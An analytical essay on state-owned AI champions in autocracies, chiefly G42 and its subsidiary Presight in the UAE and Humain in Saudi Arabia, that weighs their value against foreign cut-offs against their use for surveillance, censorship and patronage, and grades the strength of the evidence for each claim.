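# State-owned AI champions in autocracies and the concentration of power at home

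## What a state-owned AI champion is, and the two claims made about it

A state-owned AI champion is a company that a government or ruling family owns or controls and has picked to lead the country's work on artificial intelligence (AI). G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia are the best-known examples. Democracies also back national AI projects, but what such a company does for its owner matters most in an autocracy, where voters cannot remove the rulers in free elections. An autocracy can be a monarchy, a one-party state or a personal dictatorship. Backers present these companies as protection against American or Chinese control. Critics say the companies give the ruler new ways to control citizens and rivals within the elite.

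In China, by contrast, the leading AI developers are largely privately owned, and the Communist Party steers them through law, licences, contracts, party members inside the firms and small shareholdings, some of them "golden shares" that carry a board seat or a veto. Such a firm is a state-aligned developer. Critics can often establish who controls a champion from its share register, but with a state-aligned developer they have to show that the party steers it, and in which matters.

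### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on text. Training and running a model takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. People encounter models through applications such as chatbots or camera networks that recognise faces. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) so that anyone with enough compute can run and change the model.

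Engineers call these layers a stack, and no country controls a whole stack. Companies in Taiwan make 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, and at the end of 2025 the Dutch firm ASML held 90 per cent of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers depend on. Belli (2026) counts eight layers in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, including energy, connectivity and education, and concludes that most countries cannot achieve self-sufficiency.

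Sovereign AI, the aim of having models, data and computing power under national control, is a matter of degree. Nvidia, the American chip designer, defined it in a February 2024 blog post as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. By May, the company was telling investors that sovereign AI was a multibillion-dollar line of business. *The sovereignty trap*, an essay from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, compares that sales pitch with an older idea of sovereignty. In 2010 China's government declared the internet inside its borders subject to its own jurisdiction, partly to protect the party from dangerous opinions. Digital sovereignty can therefore mean independence from American technology firms, or that the state alone decides what rights people have online.

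### Protection against foreigners

An external check is a reduction in the power of a foreign state or company to cut off the AI that a country uses, watch its users, or shape what it tells them. The claim that a national AI company provides such a check can be tested separately for each of these three powers.

The danger of a cut-off became concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its top models at the time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, ending an interruption of less than three weeks, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*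 (Miller, 2026). On 17 June, while the restrictions were still in force, Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held a workshop on what countries want from sovereign AI. The resulting memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, says foreign reaction centred much more on an American "kill switch" than on the dangerous capabilities the episode had highlighted.

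South Korea provides cases for the other two tests. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the country's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for sending Korean users' data abroad without the required safeguards. This is a clear example of watching, or at least of the opportunity to watch.

Foreign shaping is harder to judge, because a government that complains of it may be objecting to a slant or to a fact. GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets held by South Korea, as disputed by Japan and South Korea. This contradicted Seoul's position and, according to Yew and colleagues, spurred Korean work on national language models. But Japan does claim the islets, so the description was arguably accurate. In an autocracy, a national model could remove facts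 as easily as slant, and the press is seldom free to tell the public which was removed.

A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a state firm runs a foreign open-weight model in its own data centre, nobody abroad can switch that copy off and users' questions stay in the country, but the model keeps any slant its original developer trained into it unless the firm retrains it. The result is roughly reversed when a home-grown model runs on a foreign company's cloud. Belli is wary of "national" systems that depend on models under outside control, and would judge a project by whether it leaves the country freer to switch providers and set conditions.

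That is a lower standard than self-sufficiency, and probably the right one. According to the Stanford memo, governments are likely to want assured access to foreign models, plus some domestic capacity in case that access fails. Even a fallback weaker than the best American model reduces the threat of a cut-off wherever an older or smaller model is good enough.

### An instrument of the ruler

Domestic power concentration is a shift of control over force, information, money or decisions towards the ruler and away from other elites, institutions and citizens. An AI company could cause this shift through money and patronage, surveillance, control of information, and government decisions.

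Money is the most ordinary of them. Even a dictator depends on a ruling coalition, the relatives, generals, officials and business owners whose support keeps him in office. A champion can give out contracts, jobs, shares and scarce chips, and its parent may be a sovereign wealth fund (a state's investment fund) with much more to give. Whoever controls the company can reward loyal supporters and withhold resources from a rival. Patronage can also work against the ruler, since a brother or cousin who runs the national AI company gains his own power base.

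Surveillance gets most of the attention. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a study of how AI systems support authoritarian practices, argue that AI sharply lowers the cost and labour of monitoring people at scale. Software that recognises faces or links administrative records does sorting that would otherwise take many police and informers. Chatbots can also be used to control information, since people who ask them about history or politics get the answers the developer allows, and a bland answer is harder to notice than a blocked website.

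Control over government decisions can shift even less visibly when a ministry lets a model rank permit applications, benefit claims or suspects. Whoever sets the model's rules then settles thousands of cases without having to persuade the officials who used to handle them. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under executive direction often escape formal oversight, particularly in security and military bodies.

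Their comparison is also a reason to be cautious about blaming state ownership. They examined six systems, one each in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and expected the features that enable abuse to vary strongly with the type of regime. But centralised administrative data, gaps in regulation and human checks that users did not follow appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. A camera network in an autocracy is therefore poor evidence about the effects of state-owned champions, because the ruler might have bought the same network from a private supplier abroad. The question is how much he gains by owning the supplier. Plausibly he gains a firm that cannot refuse him or leave the country. The value of that depends on how much power he already has, so a monarch who commands the police, the press and the treasury has less to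 gain than a president who shares control of them.

### Why both claims can be true

The two claims are compatible, though people often argue as if one had to be false. A distinction from international relations theory shows why. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) separated four meanings of sovereignty. Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders. Domestic sovereignty concerns the structure of authority inside the state and how effectively that authority regulates behaviour. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states.

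Krasner called these kinds of sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". During the Cold War, other countries recognized the eastern European states even though the Soviet Union penetrated their governments. Somalia could not regulate its borders in the late 1990s, but it could keep its Vattelian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to influence who held authority there.

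Yew and colleagues apply the scheme to AI, using "Westphalian" for Krasner's "Vattelian". They place DeepSeek's data transfers under interdependence sovereignty and the dispute over Dokdo under Westphalian sovereignty. The claim about an external check concerns these two kinds of sovereignty, while the claim about concentration concerns authority at home. A single measure can affect both. If a government moves its citizens' health and phone records from an American cloud to a data centre owned by the ruler's company, the records become harder for an American agency to reach and easier for the interior ministry. A champion that runs entirely on foreign chips, by contrast, may offer little protection from outsiders and still serve the police well.

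Domestic sovereignty, in Krasner's scheme, does not imply concentrated power. It concerns how authority is organised and how well it works, and its forms include republics and federations as well as monarchies. A democracy with honest courts and a competent tax office has plenty of it. To show concentration, a critic must also show that control moved towards the ruler and away from somebody else, such as a ministry, a court or a rival branch of the family. The ruler's motive is little help in showing this. Krasner argues in *Sovereignty* that rulers throughout history have acted from a desire to stay in power, with little regard for international principle. If he is right, a ruler would welcome protection from foreigners and control at home for the same reason, and his speeches about independence would not show which he was getting.

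### The case for sovereign AI, and Freedom House's objection

Governments have legitimate reasons to want their own AI. One is to serve local languages better. Yew and colleagues report that SEA-LION, a model developed by Singapore's government, performs better on Indonesian languages than leading corporate models. Another is data protection, since a tax office may reasonably not want its records on servers under a foreign court's jurisdiction. Oil exporters in particular hope that AI will diversify their economies. Poorer countries fear a future in which they supply data and buy back finished models, a concern DFRLab takes seriously even though it warns against the sovereignty label. The block of June 2026 strengthened the fear of being cut off. It is less clear how much of this national projects can deliver, since many lack clear funding and technical expertise, according to the Stanford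 memo.

Freedom House, a Washington organisation that scores countries on political rights and internet freedom, accepts much of that case. Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) lists local context, economic opportunity and national security as potential benefits of AI sovereignty, and censorship, surveillance and a fragmented internet as risks. Where criticising the ruler is a crime, a developer under government oversight is likely to keep such criticism out of its model's answers, and can easily use respect for local culture as an excuse. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, the state science agency released a language model, Pathumma, in early 2025 with the stated aim of understanding Thai culture.

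Freedom House expects AI investment to make surveillance more effective in the hands of governments that already have a record of monitoring human rights defenders, such as the United Arab Emirates. As an example of fragmentation, it cites an Iranian plan for a national AI platform that would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. Democracies run some of the same risks, but two Freedom House researchers argue in Just Security that the danger is more acute in autocracies because civil society there can barely hold the government to account.

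Freedom House presents all of this as a risk, using "may" and "could" in most of the important sentences. Its firmest finding is about rules, which in China and Vietnam require chatbots to follow the party line on sensitive topics. It gives a reason to be suspicious of Pathumma but no example of a censored answer. In the next year's edition of the survey, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson (2026) repeated the concern that AI models can reinforce censorship in Russia and China. However, the isolation from the global internet that he documents in Russia and Iran came from shutdowns, restrictions on circumvention tools and control over internet providers, and national AI models had no visible part in it.

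### Four grades of evidence

Several steps separate the claim that "the ruler's family owns the company" from the claim that "the company keeps the ruler in power", and each needs its own evidence. Much of the writing on this subject skips them. An invented example shows the steps.

Suppose the king of Kestria founds a company, Kestria AI. The share register lists the royal investment fund as owner of 80 per cent, and the king's brother chairs the board. This is the lowest grade of evidence because it shows only that the king controls the company, which might do nothing except translate tax forms.

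Then a journalist obtains a contract under which Kestria AI supplied the interior ministry with software that picks out faces in footage of crowds. The contract is evidence that the company sold a tool of control, which is the second grade. The software may still have never worked or never been used, as happens with plenty of software that ministries buy.

The third grade is evidence that somebody used the tool, such as a prosecutor's file at a student's trial that includes a match the software made at a banned march. The police might have found her without the software, through an informer or her own posts.

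The fourth grade requires someone to measure the effect. The ministry was short of money, so it installed the software in half of Kestria's cities in March and in the rest in November. A researcher compares the two groups over the summer and finds that protests fell by 40 per cent in the cities that had the software and by 10 per cent in the others. The gap of 30 percentage points is an estimate of the software's effect, provided the ministry did not start with cities where unrest was about to fade anyway. The estimate covers only the effect on citizens, and it would take a separate measurement to find out whether the king has a firmer grip on his generals.

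Grading is harder because autocracies publish little about their security services. Sania and colleagues chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, and they acknowledge gaps even in those. A case at the second grade may well have evidence for the third that nobody outside the ministry has seen, but it can't be moved up until someone produces that evidence.

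## G42 and Abu Dhabi's ruling family

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business. The company has since become Abu Dhabi's AI champion, with interests in data centres, health care, mapping and software for governments. Abu Dhabi is the largest and richest of the seven emirates that form the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and its ruler, Mohamed bin Zayed, is also president of the federation. Tahnoon, his brother, chairs G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi.

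### Who owns the company

Press accounts commonly call Tahnoon G42's controlling shareholder. They are probably right, but the securities filings show only who owns G42's subsidiary Presight, not who owns G42. Presight sells data analysis to governments and has traded on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange since March 2023. Its 2025 annual report puts G42's stake at 68.4 per cent. Presight's published shareholder list shows International Tech Group with 15 per cent, an affiliate of the state oil company ADNOC with 4 per cent, and all other investors with the remaining 12.6 per cent. Presight's *Review report and condensed consolidated interim financial information* (2026) names G42 as the "controlling party" and describes it as a private company registered in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone.

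G42 itself has no stock market listing, so it doesn't have to make that kind of disclosure to investors. The evidence linking it to Tahnoon is his role as founder, his chairmanship, and the accounts of journalists and analysts. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by four American researchers who visited the country in late 2024, treats him as being in charge of G42. Neither CSIS nor The Wire China gives the size of his holding.

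G42 has also brought in other shareholders. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, took a minority stake in 2020 in exchange for two of its own companies, the technology firm Injazat and the data centre operator Khazna, as Khan reported in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. The American private equity firm Silver Lake paid about $800 million for a minority stake in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024.

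This first-grade evidence is good evidence that Tahnoon controls G42, but it is much weaker on whether he owns it. If the state owns the company, Tahnoon runs it as an official whom the ruler can replace, whereas if he owns it himself, he keeps it when he loses his posts.

An accurate filing can also omit a person who has influence over a shareholder. CSIS describes Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that advertises $105 billion of assets, as overseen by Tahnoon, the national security adviser. Lunate also appears in *Principal Stockholders*, a chapter of the 2026 share prospectus of Cerebras, an American chip designer. According to the prospectus, Lunate is majority-owned by a company called Chimera, which is controlled by its board of directors. This account of Lunate's ownership does not mention Tahnoon. Both descriptions may be correct, because securities rules cover who has the power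 to vote or sell the shares and do not require disclosure of who influences a board.

### MGX and the family's money abroad

In March 2024, Mubadala, G42 and a state council on AI announced the creation of MGX, an AI investment company that Tahnoon chairs. By June 2026 it had raised close to $50 billion for a single fund, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). The money came from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had not relied on outside investors in this way before.

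Sources agree that Tahnoon controls MGX but disagree about who owns it. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by the opposition members of a US Senate committee, says he does. CSIS and Dina describe Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, which would make MGX largely a joint venture between a state fund and a company that Tahnoon controls. The second account looks better, because the Democrats cite only a company profile and press coverage for theirs, and the attendance at MGX's October 2026 board meeting fits a joint venture. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), a state news agency text that a Dubai newspaper carried, lists Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, among those who attended with Tahnoon.

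At that meeting the board reviewed MGX's part in a $65 billion funding round for Anthropic, its investment in Elon Musk's SpaceX, and revenue growth at OpenAI. Shares in American developers do not seem to protect the UAE from an American cut-off, since MGX already held a stake in Anthropic when the block of June 2026 happened. A minority shareholder gets a share of the profits and perhaps some access to management, but it cannot overrule a government order.

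If the Democrats are right, Tahnoon has bought influence in Washington more directly. They write that four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he signed a deal to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for half a billion dollars. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. At the time, the US government was deciding how many advanced chips G42 could buy. The Democrats suggest that this sequence of events raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme, but the sequence alone doesn't prove one, and their report is a partisan document that relies mostly on newspaper investigations. It is harder to dispute that the same few men represented a security official's private investment, the national AI company and, in effect, the country.

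### When the customer is also the supplier

In most countries, a security service that wants software to join phone records to camera footage needs a supplier. The supplier's directors may worry about the company's reputation or ask for a legal opinion, its investors may object, and a regulator may want to know how long anyone keeps the data. Any of these people can refuse or at least slow things down, and any of them might talk to a journalist.

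As national security adviser, Tahnoon is on the customer's side of that transaction, and as chairman of G42 he is also on the supplier's. He also chairs MGX, which gives him a say over a large pool of capital. CSIS calls him the head of a reported $1.5 trillion sovereign wealth empire. Because he holds all three roles, an official, an executive or a fund manager who objects has nobody independent to appeal to. The roles don't mean that he personally approves each purchase, and the chain of command in the Emirati intelligence services is secret.

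Some of the executives below him also hold government posts. Presight's chairman, Sultan Al Jaber, is a cabinet minister and runs ADNOC. ADNOC owns shares in Presight through an affiliate and is a large customer of Presight's energy subsidiary. The vice-chairman, Mansoor Al Mansoori, is chief executive of G42 International. He also sits on Abu Dhabi's Executive Council (the emirate's cabinet) and chairs its Department of Health. G42 co-owns the health group M42 with Mubadala, according to M42 (2026), so a G42 executive heads the authority that regulates a company G42 partly owns.

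Presight classes three of its directors as independent. One manages government relations for ADQ, another Abu Dhabi state fund, and a second used to work at Abu Dhabi Police headquarters. They may well be independent of G42 in the sense that stock exchange rules intend, but a citizen worried about surveillance would care about their independence from the state.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. The UAE has about a million citizens and few experienced managers, and its rulers have long moved the same trusted people between ministries and companies. CSIS concluded that AI is a genuine national priority for the country. One foreign official told its researchers that Tahnoon expects AI to be able to do any human job soon. If he believes this, he would want to run the national AI company even if he had no interest in surveilling dissidents.

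There may also have been little power left to concentrate. The UAE bans political parties, and its federal assembly can only advise. Even under a different owner, G42 would not have faced a hostile parliament or an investigative press. Tahnoon mostly gains speed and secrecy from the arrangement, along with a supplier that no foreign government can easily talk out of a sale.

### Power among the brothers

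Power that Tahnoon gains does not automatically go to Mohamed, the ruler. In March 2023 Mohamed settled the succession by naming his eldest son, Khaled, crown prince of Abu Dhabi, passing over his own brothers. Brothers had inherited before, and Mohamed himself had succeeded his half-brother Khalifa in 2022. At the same time he made his brother Mansour a vice-president of the UAE and his brothers Tahnoon and Hazza deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi. Earlier that month Tahnoon had become chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund, and Mansour had become chairman of Mubadala.

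The family has not published any terms, so calling this a bargain is an inference, but a natural one, because the brothers accepted a nephew as heir and each kept or received a large domain. On this reading, G42 and MGX are part of Tahnoon's reward for supporting the succession. The AI champion gives a powerful member of the ruling coalition a reason to uphold the settlement, and it also makes him more powerful.

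Mansour chairs Mubadala, which owns a stake in Tahnoon's G42 and helped to found his investment vehicle, MGX. There was a clear commercial reason for the partnership, since Mubadala had data centres that G42 wanted, and the G42 stake predates Mansour's chairmanship by more than two years. But Mubadala's involvement also gives Mansour's institution a financial interest in Tahnoon's success, and probably some sight of the accounts, so neither brother can treat the AI business as entirely his own.

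Mohamed appoints the national security adviser and the heads of the state funds, so he can take those posts back from Tahnoon. Removing Tahnoon from a company in which he owns the controlling shares would be more awkward, particularly if its systems hold records on other members of the elite. Nobody outside the family can tell whether this is a realistic worry. Khaled will probably have more difficulty dealing with Tahnoon when he inherits, because his uncle will have run both the security portfolio and the AI supplier for years.

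Power in the UAE has fairly clearly shifted towards the Al Nahyan family and away from everyone else. Within the family, the evidence suggests that the brothers have divided the gains among themselves, and G42 may limit the next ruler's freedom as much as it expands the current ruler's.

### DarkMatter, Project Raven and ToTok

The surveillance record predates G42. In 2015 Peng Xiao, a former chief technology officer of the American software firm MicroStrategy, became chief executive of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati company DarkMatter. (This Pegasus is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.) He later ran G42 and was still its chief executive in October 2026, when *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) covered his appearance at a Dubai conference.

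DarkMatter hired former American intelligence officials to build a hacking operation that later spied on opponents of the Emirati government. Reuters exposed the operation, known internally as Project Raven, in 2019, and The Wire China relies on that investigation. CSIS, citing *Wired*, says the government and DarkMatter carried out years of covert hacking and mass surveillance against journalists and human rights activists. In 2021, three of the American operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over hacking for the UAE.

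This is evidence of the third grade, that somebody used the tools. It is strong by the standards of the subject, but it is about DarkMatter. G42 was founded in 2018 and did not run Project Raven in the period that Reuters described. Xiao headed a sister business, and neither The Wire China nor CSIS says that he took part in the hacking. Raven also wasn't an AI project in any important sense, since it depended on skilled people breaking into phones and computers.

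Two things connect DarkMatter to G42. DarkMatter dissolved after the 2019 scandal, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it, according to CSIS. The importance of this connection depends on whether G42 took over the hackers and their files or only some office leases and ordinary software contracts, which CSIS does not specify. The other connection is personnel. The Wire China found that Presight's chief technology officer, Zhou Xiaodong, had worked at Pegasus, as had Xiao. Presight's own biography of Zhou mentions his time at MicroStrategy but not at Pegasus.

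ToTok, a free messaging and calling app, spread quickly in 2019, partly because the UAE blocks internet calls on WhatsApp and Skype. *The Wire China* reports that Xiao and G42 helped create it with technology from Yeecall, a Beijing company. *The New York Times* reported that the Emirati government used the app to spy on millions of phones. The Senate Banking Democrats quote a later *Times* article, which reported that American intelligence agencies had identified ToTok as a tool for tracking users' movements and conversations.

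An app like this can collect data without hidden malware, because people who want to make calls willingly give it their contacts, their location and the use of their microphone, and whoever runs the servers can collect what passes through. Blocking the foreign alternatives then pushes people to use it. In the language of sovereign AI, the country had replaced a foreign service with a national one. That stopped the foreign company from monitoring those calls but, if the *Times* was right, allowed the government to monitor them.

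ToTok therefore also reaches the third grade, with G42 much more directly involved. The weak point is that the central claim rests on a judgement by American intelligence agencies that outsiders cannot check, and the app's makers denied that it spied on anyone. The claim is still more likely true than not, because the agencies are well placed to know and Washington had little reason to embarrass a close partner with an invented story. But it covers only the collection of data. None of these accounts shows what the government did with the data, such as whether the police arrested anyone because of it, and none includes an estimate of an effect on dissent.

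In a late 2023 reply to The Wire China, G42 cited "responsible AI solutions", shared values and its work on governance and ethics. The passages the outlet printed do not address DarkMatter or ToTok. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that has investigated G42, told the outlet that any partnership giving the company capabilities or data deserves scrutiny, because the company might also use them for intelligence purposes. He raised this as a question, which G42's general statement about ethics doesn't answer.

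### What Presight sells to police and censors

The best source for the years since ToTok is Presight, because it publicly advertises its products. Its AI-Policing Suite combines data analysis, computer vision (software that interprets images) and AI tools for examining seized phones and computers. In its 2025 annual report, Presight lists Abu Dhabi Police, the Public Prosecution and the UAE Cyber Security Council among its partners, and it tells investors that its products power "national security infrastructure". The 2026 accounts list installing and maintaining surveillance systems among one subsidiary's activities.

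Police work has been central to Presight's business from early on. At the World Police Summit in 2023, Zhou Xiaodong said that "law enforcement is our main pillar", and Presight exhibited a robotic police dog and a forensic laboratory for extracting material from phones, laptops and servers. By 2025 it was presenting itself more broadly, and it now divides its business into energy, public services (which include public safety), smart cities, finance and education.

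The most revealing product in the annual report is the Unified Media AI and Analytics Platform, which Presight and the UAE Media Council, the federal regulator, launched in 2025. The council's secretary general, Mohammed Al Shehhi, says in the report that the platform is meant to ensure that "all content pending publication" meets the country's legal, ethical and cultural standards. His council is the customer, and he is describing censorship before publication. Human censors can read only so much, so they tend to concentrate on prominent outlets and punish the rest afterwards. Software that reads everything could make it practical to check small publishers before publication too.

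Presight also sells News Pulse, which monitors news coverage in real time and helps organisations respond. A company's press office would buy the same product, so selling it proves little on its own. Presight lists the National Media Office, a government body, as a partner. Presight's vice-chairman, Mansoor Al Mansoori, appears to be the office's director general, though his Presight biography gives the body a slightly different name.

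This evidence is second-grade, showing that the company sold a tool of control, and it is unusually solid. A listed company has some incentive to exaggerate the importance of its products, but inventing clients would be a legal risk. Presight also reports that it "continued to scale" the policing suite in 2025, which implies that somebody uses it. A firm third-grade finding would need a specific case, such as a court file that includes a match from the suite, or an article that the media platform stopped. The annual report describes neither, and it gives no measured effect on crime, protest or the press.

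The company defends its systems as responsible and secure. Presight holds certificates under international standards for information security and privacy management, among others, and renewed nine of them in 2025. These certificates show that a company has procedures for protecting data from loss and intruders, but they don't limit what a lawful customer may do with that data. In the UAE, the customer is usually the government, which also makes the law.

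Presight, which serves the police and prosecutors, now also works inside the financial system. The UAE's central bank (CBUAE) announced a joint venture with it to support the country's financial infrastructure. Presight's majority owner also co-owns a large health group. The venture need not give the police any access to payments, and a central bank has good reasons to want a local supplier. But if a future government wanted to combine police, health and financial records, it would need the cooperation of one supplier, where it might once have needed several.

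Foreign sales made up 38.5 per cent of Presight's revenue in 2025, up from 23 per cent the year before, with projects in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Albania. A company that wants contracts in Europe has some reason to avoid another scandal like ToTok. But some of Presight's foreign customers want much the same things as its customers at home, and an autocrat in Central Asia who switches to Abu Dhabi still relies on a foreign supplier.

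### The Emirati models

The UAE's best-known language model, Falcon, comes not from G42 but from the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. Inception, a G42 company, built the Arabic and English model Jais in 2023 with the chip designer Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university. MBZUAI leads work on the K2 family and developed the reasoning model K2 Think with G42 in 2025. The first version of K2 Think started from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so any slant in Qwen's training could have carried over into a model that Abu Dhabi presented as its own.

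G42 and the institutes are closely linked. Mansoor Al Mansoori of G42 International sits on the board of the research council behind Falcon and is also a trustee of MBZUAI, according to the *Annual Report 2025 Governance report* of Space42, a satellite and mapping company he chairs. MBZUAI provided 62 per cent of the chip designer Cerebras's revenue in 2025 and G42 another 24 per cent. Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, an analyst's reading of the company's share prospectus, treats the two customers as related entities. Anyone who wanted to set political rules for Emirati models would not have to negotiate with rival organisations.

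That argument is about opportunity and leaves open how the models answer questions about, say, the jailed human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, the UAE's role in Sudan's civil war, or the 2023 succession. Developers can shape such answers by choosing the training data, fine-tuning the model on approved replies, adding standing instructions to every conversation, or filtering out certain outputs. A refusal looks much the same to the user whichever method produced it.

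In October 2023, OpenAI announced that G42 could deploy OpenAI's technology in the UAE and the wider region. If ChatGPT were adapted for the UAE, OpenAI would have trained the underlying model, and local rules would most likely be applied through fine-tuning, instructions or filters. ChatGPT might then decline to discuss Emirati politics in the UAE but discuss it freely in another country.

Researchers could usefully test Falcon, Jais and K2 by asking them and a few foreign models the same political questions many times, in Arabic and English. Readers who don't know which model wrote which answer would then mark the omissions and errors. The developers have released open weights for all three Emirati families, so researchers abroad can run them without anyone's permission. The adapted ChatGPT would be harder to test, because researchers would need access to the version Emirati users get and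 would have to compare it with the ordinary one. Without such results, nobody can grade the models' political content. The ownership evidence identifies the people who could censor the models, but it doesn't prove that they do.

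## Humain and Saudi Arabia's crown prince

The ownership of Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI champion, is much easier to establish than that of G42. Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is prime minister and has for years run the kingdom on behalf of his father, King Salman, launched the company on 12 May 2025. PIF's launch announcement, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), names him as chairman of both Humain and PIF. G42's chairman, by comparison, is the brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler.

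Humain runs data centres, sells cloud computing and develops an Arabic language model called ALLaM. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists its other products as a chatbot called Humain Chat, Horizon computers and an AI operating system called Humain One. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, came from Aramco, the state oil company.

### Who owns Humain

The PIF owned all of Humain at first. In October 2025 it signed an outline agreement to bring in Aramco, and the deal closed on 1 November 2026, according to *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (Arab News, 2026). Aramco now owns 49 per cent and the PIF owns 51 per cent. For its stake, Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and AI assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

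Aramco's shares trade on the Saudi stock exchange, so the deal might look like an opening to private investors. It barely is one. Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* puts the government's stake in Aramco at 81.48 per cent at the end of 2025, and the stake of the PIF and its companies at 16 per cent. The public held 2.48 per cent and Aramco itself the remaining 0.04 per cent. The Saudi state's look-through share of Humain, which counts what it owns through Aramco as well as through the PIF, is therefore:

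51% + 49% × (81.48% + 16.00%) = 98.8%

Aramco's public shareholders indirectly own about 1.2 per cent of Humain. Aramco is unlikely to act as a check on the PIF, because the PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, also chairs Aramco.

This is first-grade evidence of control, and stronger than the equivalent evidence for G42. The evidence for the chairmanship dates from the 2025 launch, but the announcement of the Aramco deal does not mention a change of chairman. The evidence also points to a different kind of control, because Mohammed bin Salman controls Humain through his offices. A successor who took over those offices would also get the company, which may not be true of Tahnoon's posts and G42.

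### What a public share sale would change

Amin wants to list Humain in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he was hiring a team to prepare. *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) links the plan to a shortage of cash at the PIF, which has been pressing the companies it created to rely less on state money. An adviser quoted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) expects a listing to bring permanent capital, audited accounts and cheaper debt.

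Humain's accounts would be the most useful part of a New York listing for outside researchers, as Presight's have been for those studying G42. The prospectus would have to describe Humain's largest customers and its dealings with other state bodies, so a big contract with the interior ministry would be hard to leave out. Smaller contracts could still go unreported, and American rules allow companies to black out sensitive terms.

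Selling shares in Humain to outsiders would hardly change who controls it. Outside shareholders could sue or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the crown prince. If Humain issued enough new shares to give them 10 per cent, the PIF would fall to 45.9 per cent and lose its majority, but Aramco would have 44.1 per cent, and the state's total share through the two would still be about 89 per cent. The government sold 1.73 per cent of Aramco itself to the public in 2019 and another 0.65 per cent in 2024, but Aramco still warns in its annual report that the government can raise or lower the kingdom's maximum oil output for any reason.

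### How the PIF became the crown prince's fund

Until 2015 the PIF was a fairly quiet holding company under the finance ministry. In March of that year, two months after Salman became king, the cabinet moved it to an economic council led by Mohammed bin Salman, who also became the fund's chairman. He was still second in line to the throne at the end of that year, and replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince in June 2017.

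That November the authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. The government called this an anti-corruption campaign and later said it had recovered more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion) in settlements. Some of the detainees may well have been corrupt, but the state settled most of the cases in private, so outsiders can't tell which. Either way, the campaign showed other wealthy Saudis that their fortunes depended on the crown prince.

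Under him, the fund's assets grew from $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion, according to PIF (2026). Part of the increase came from Aramco shares that the state transferred to the PIF and its companies in three steps between 2022 and 2024. The last transfer, 8 per cent of Aramco, was worth $163 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Arab News' *Saudi Aramco's 4% stakes transferred to PIF's Sanabil Investments*, which covers the second transfer, gives the official reasons as diversifying the economy and strengthening the PIF's finances and credit rating.

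Those are ordinary reasons to put money into a fund, but the transfers also changed who decides how to spend the income. Aramco paid $85.5 billion in dividends in 2025, and a 16 per cent share of that is about $13.7 billion. If the government had kept the shares, that money would have gone into the state budget, where ministries compete for it. The PIF invests outside the budget, under a board that the crown prince chairs. Since he is also prime minister, the transfers probably took power mainly from the finance ministry, which once had a say over both the budget and the fund.

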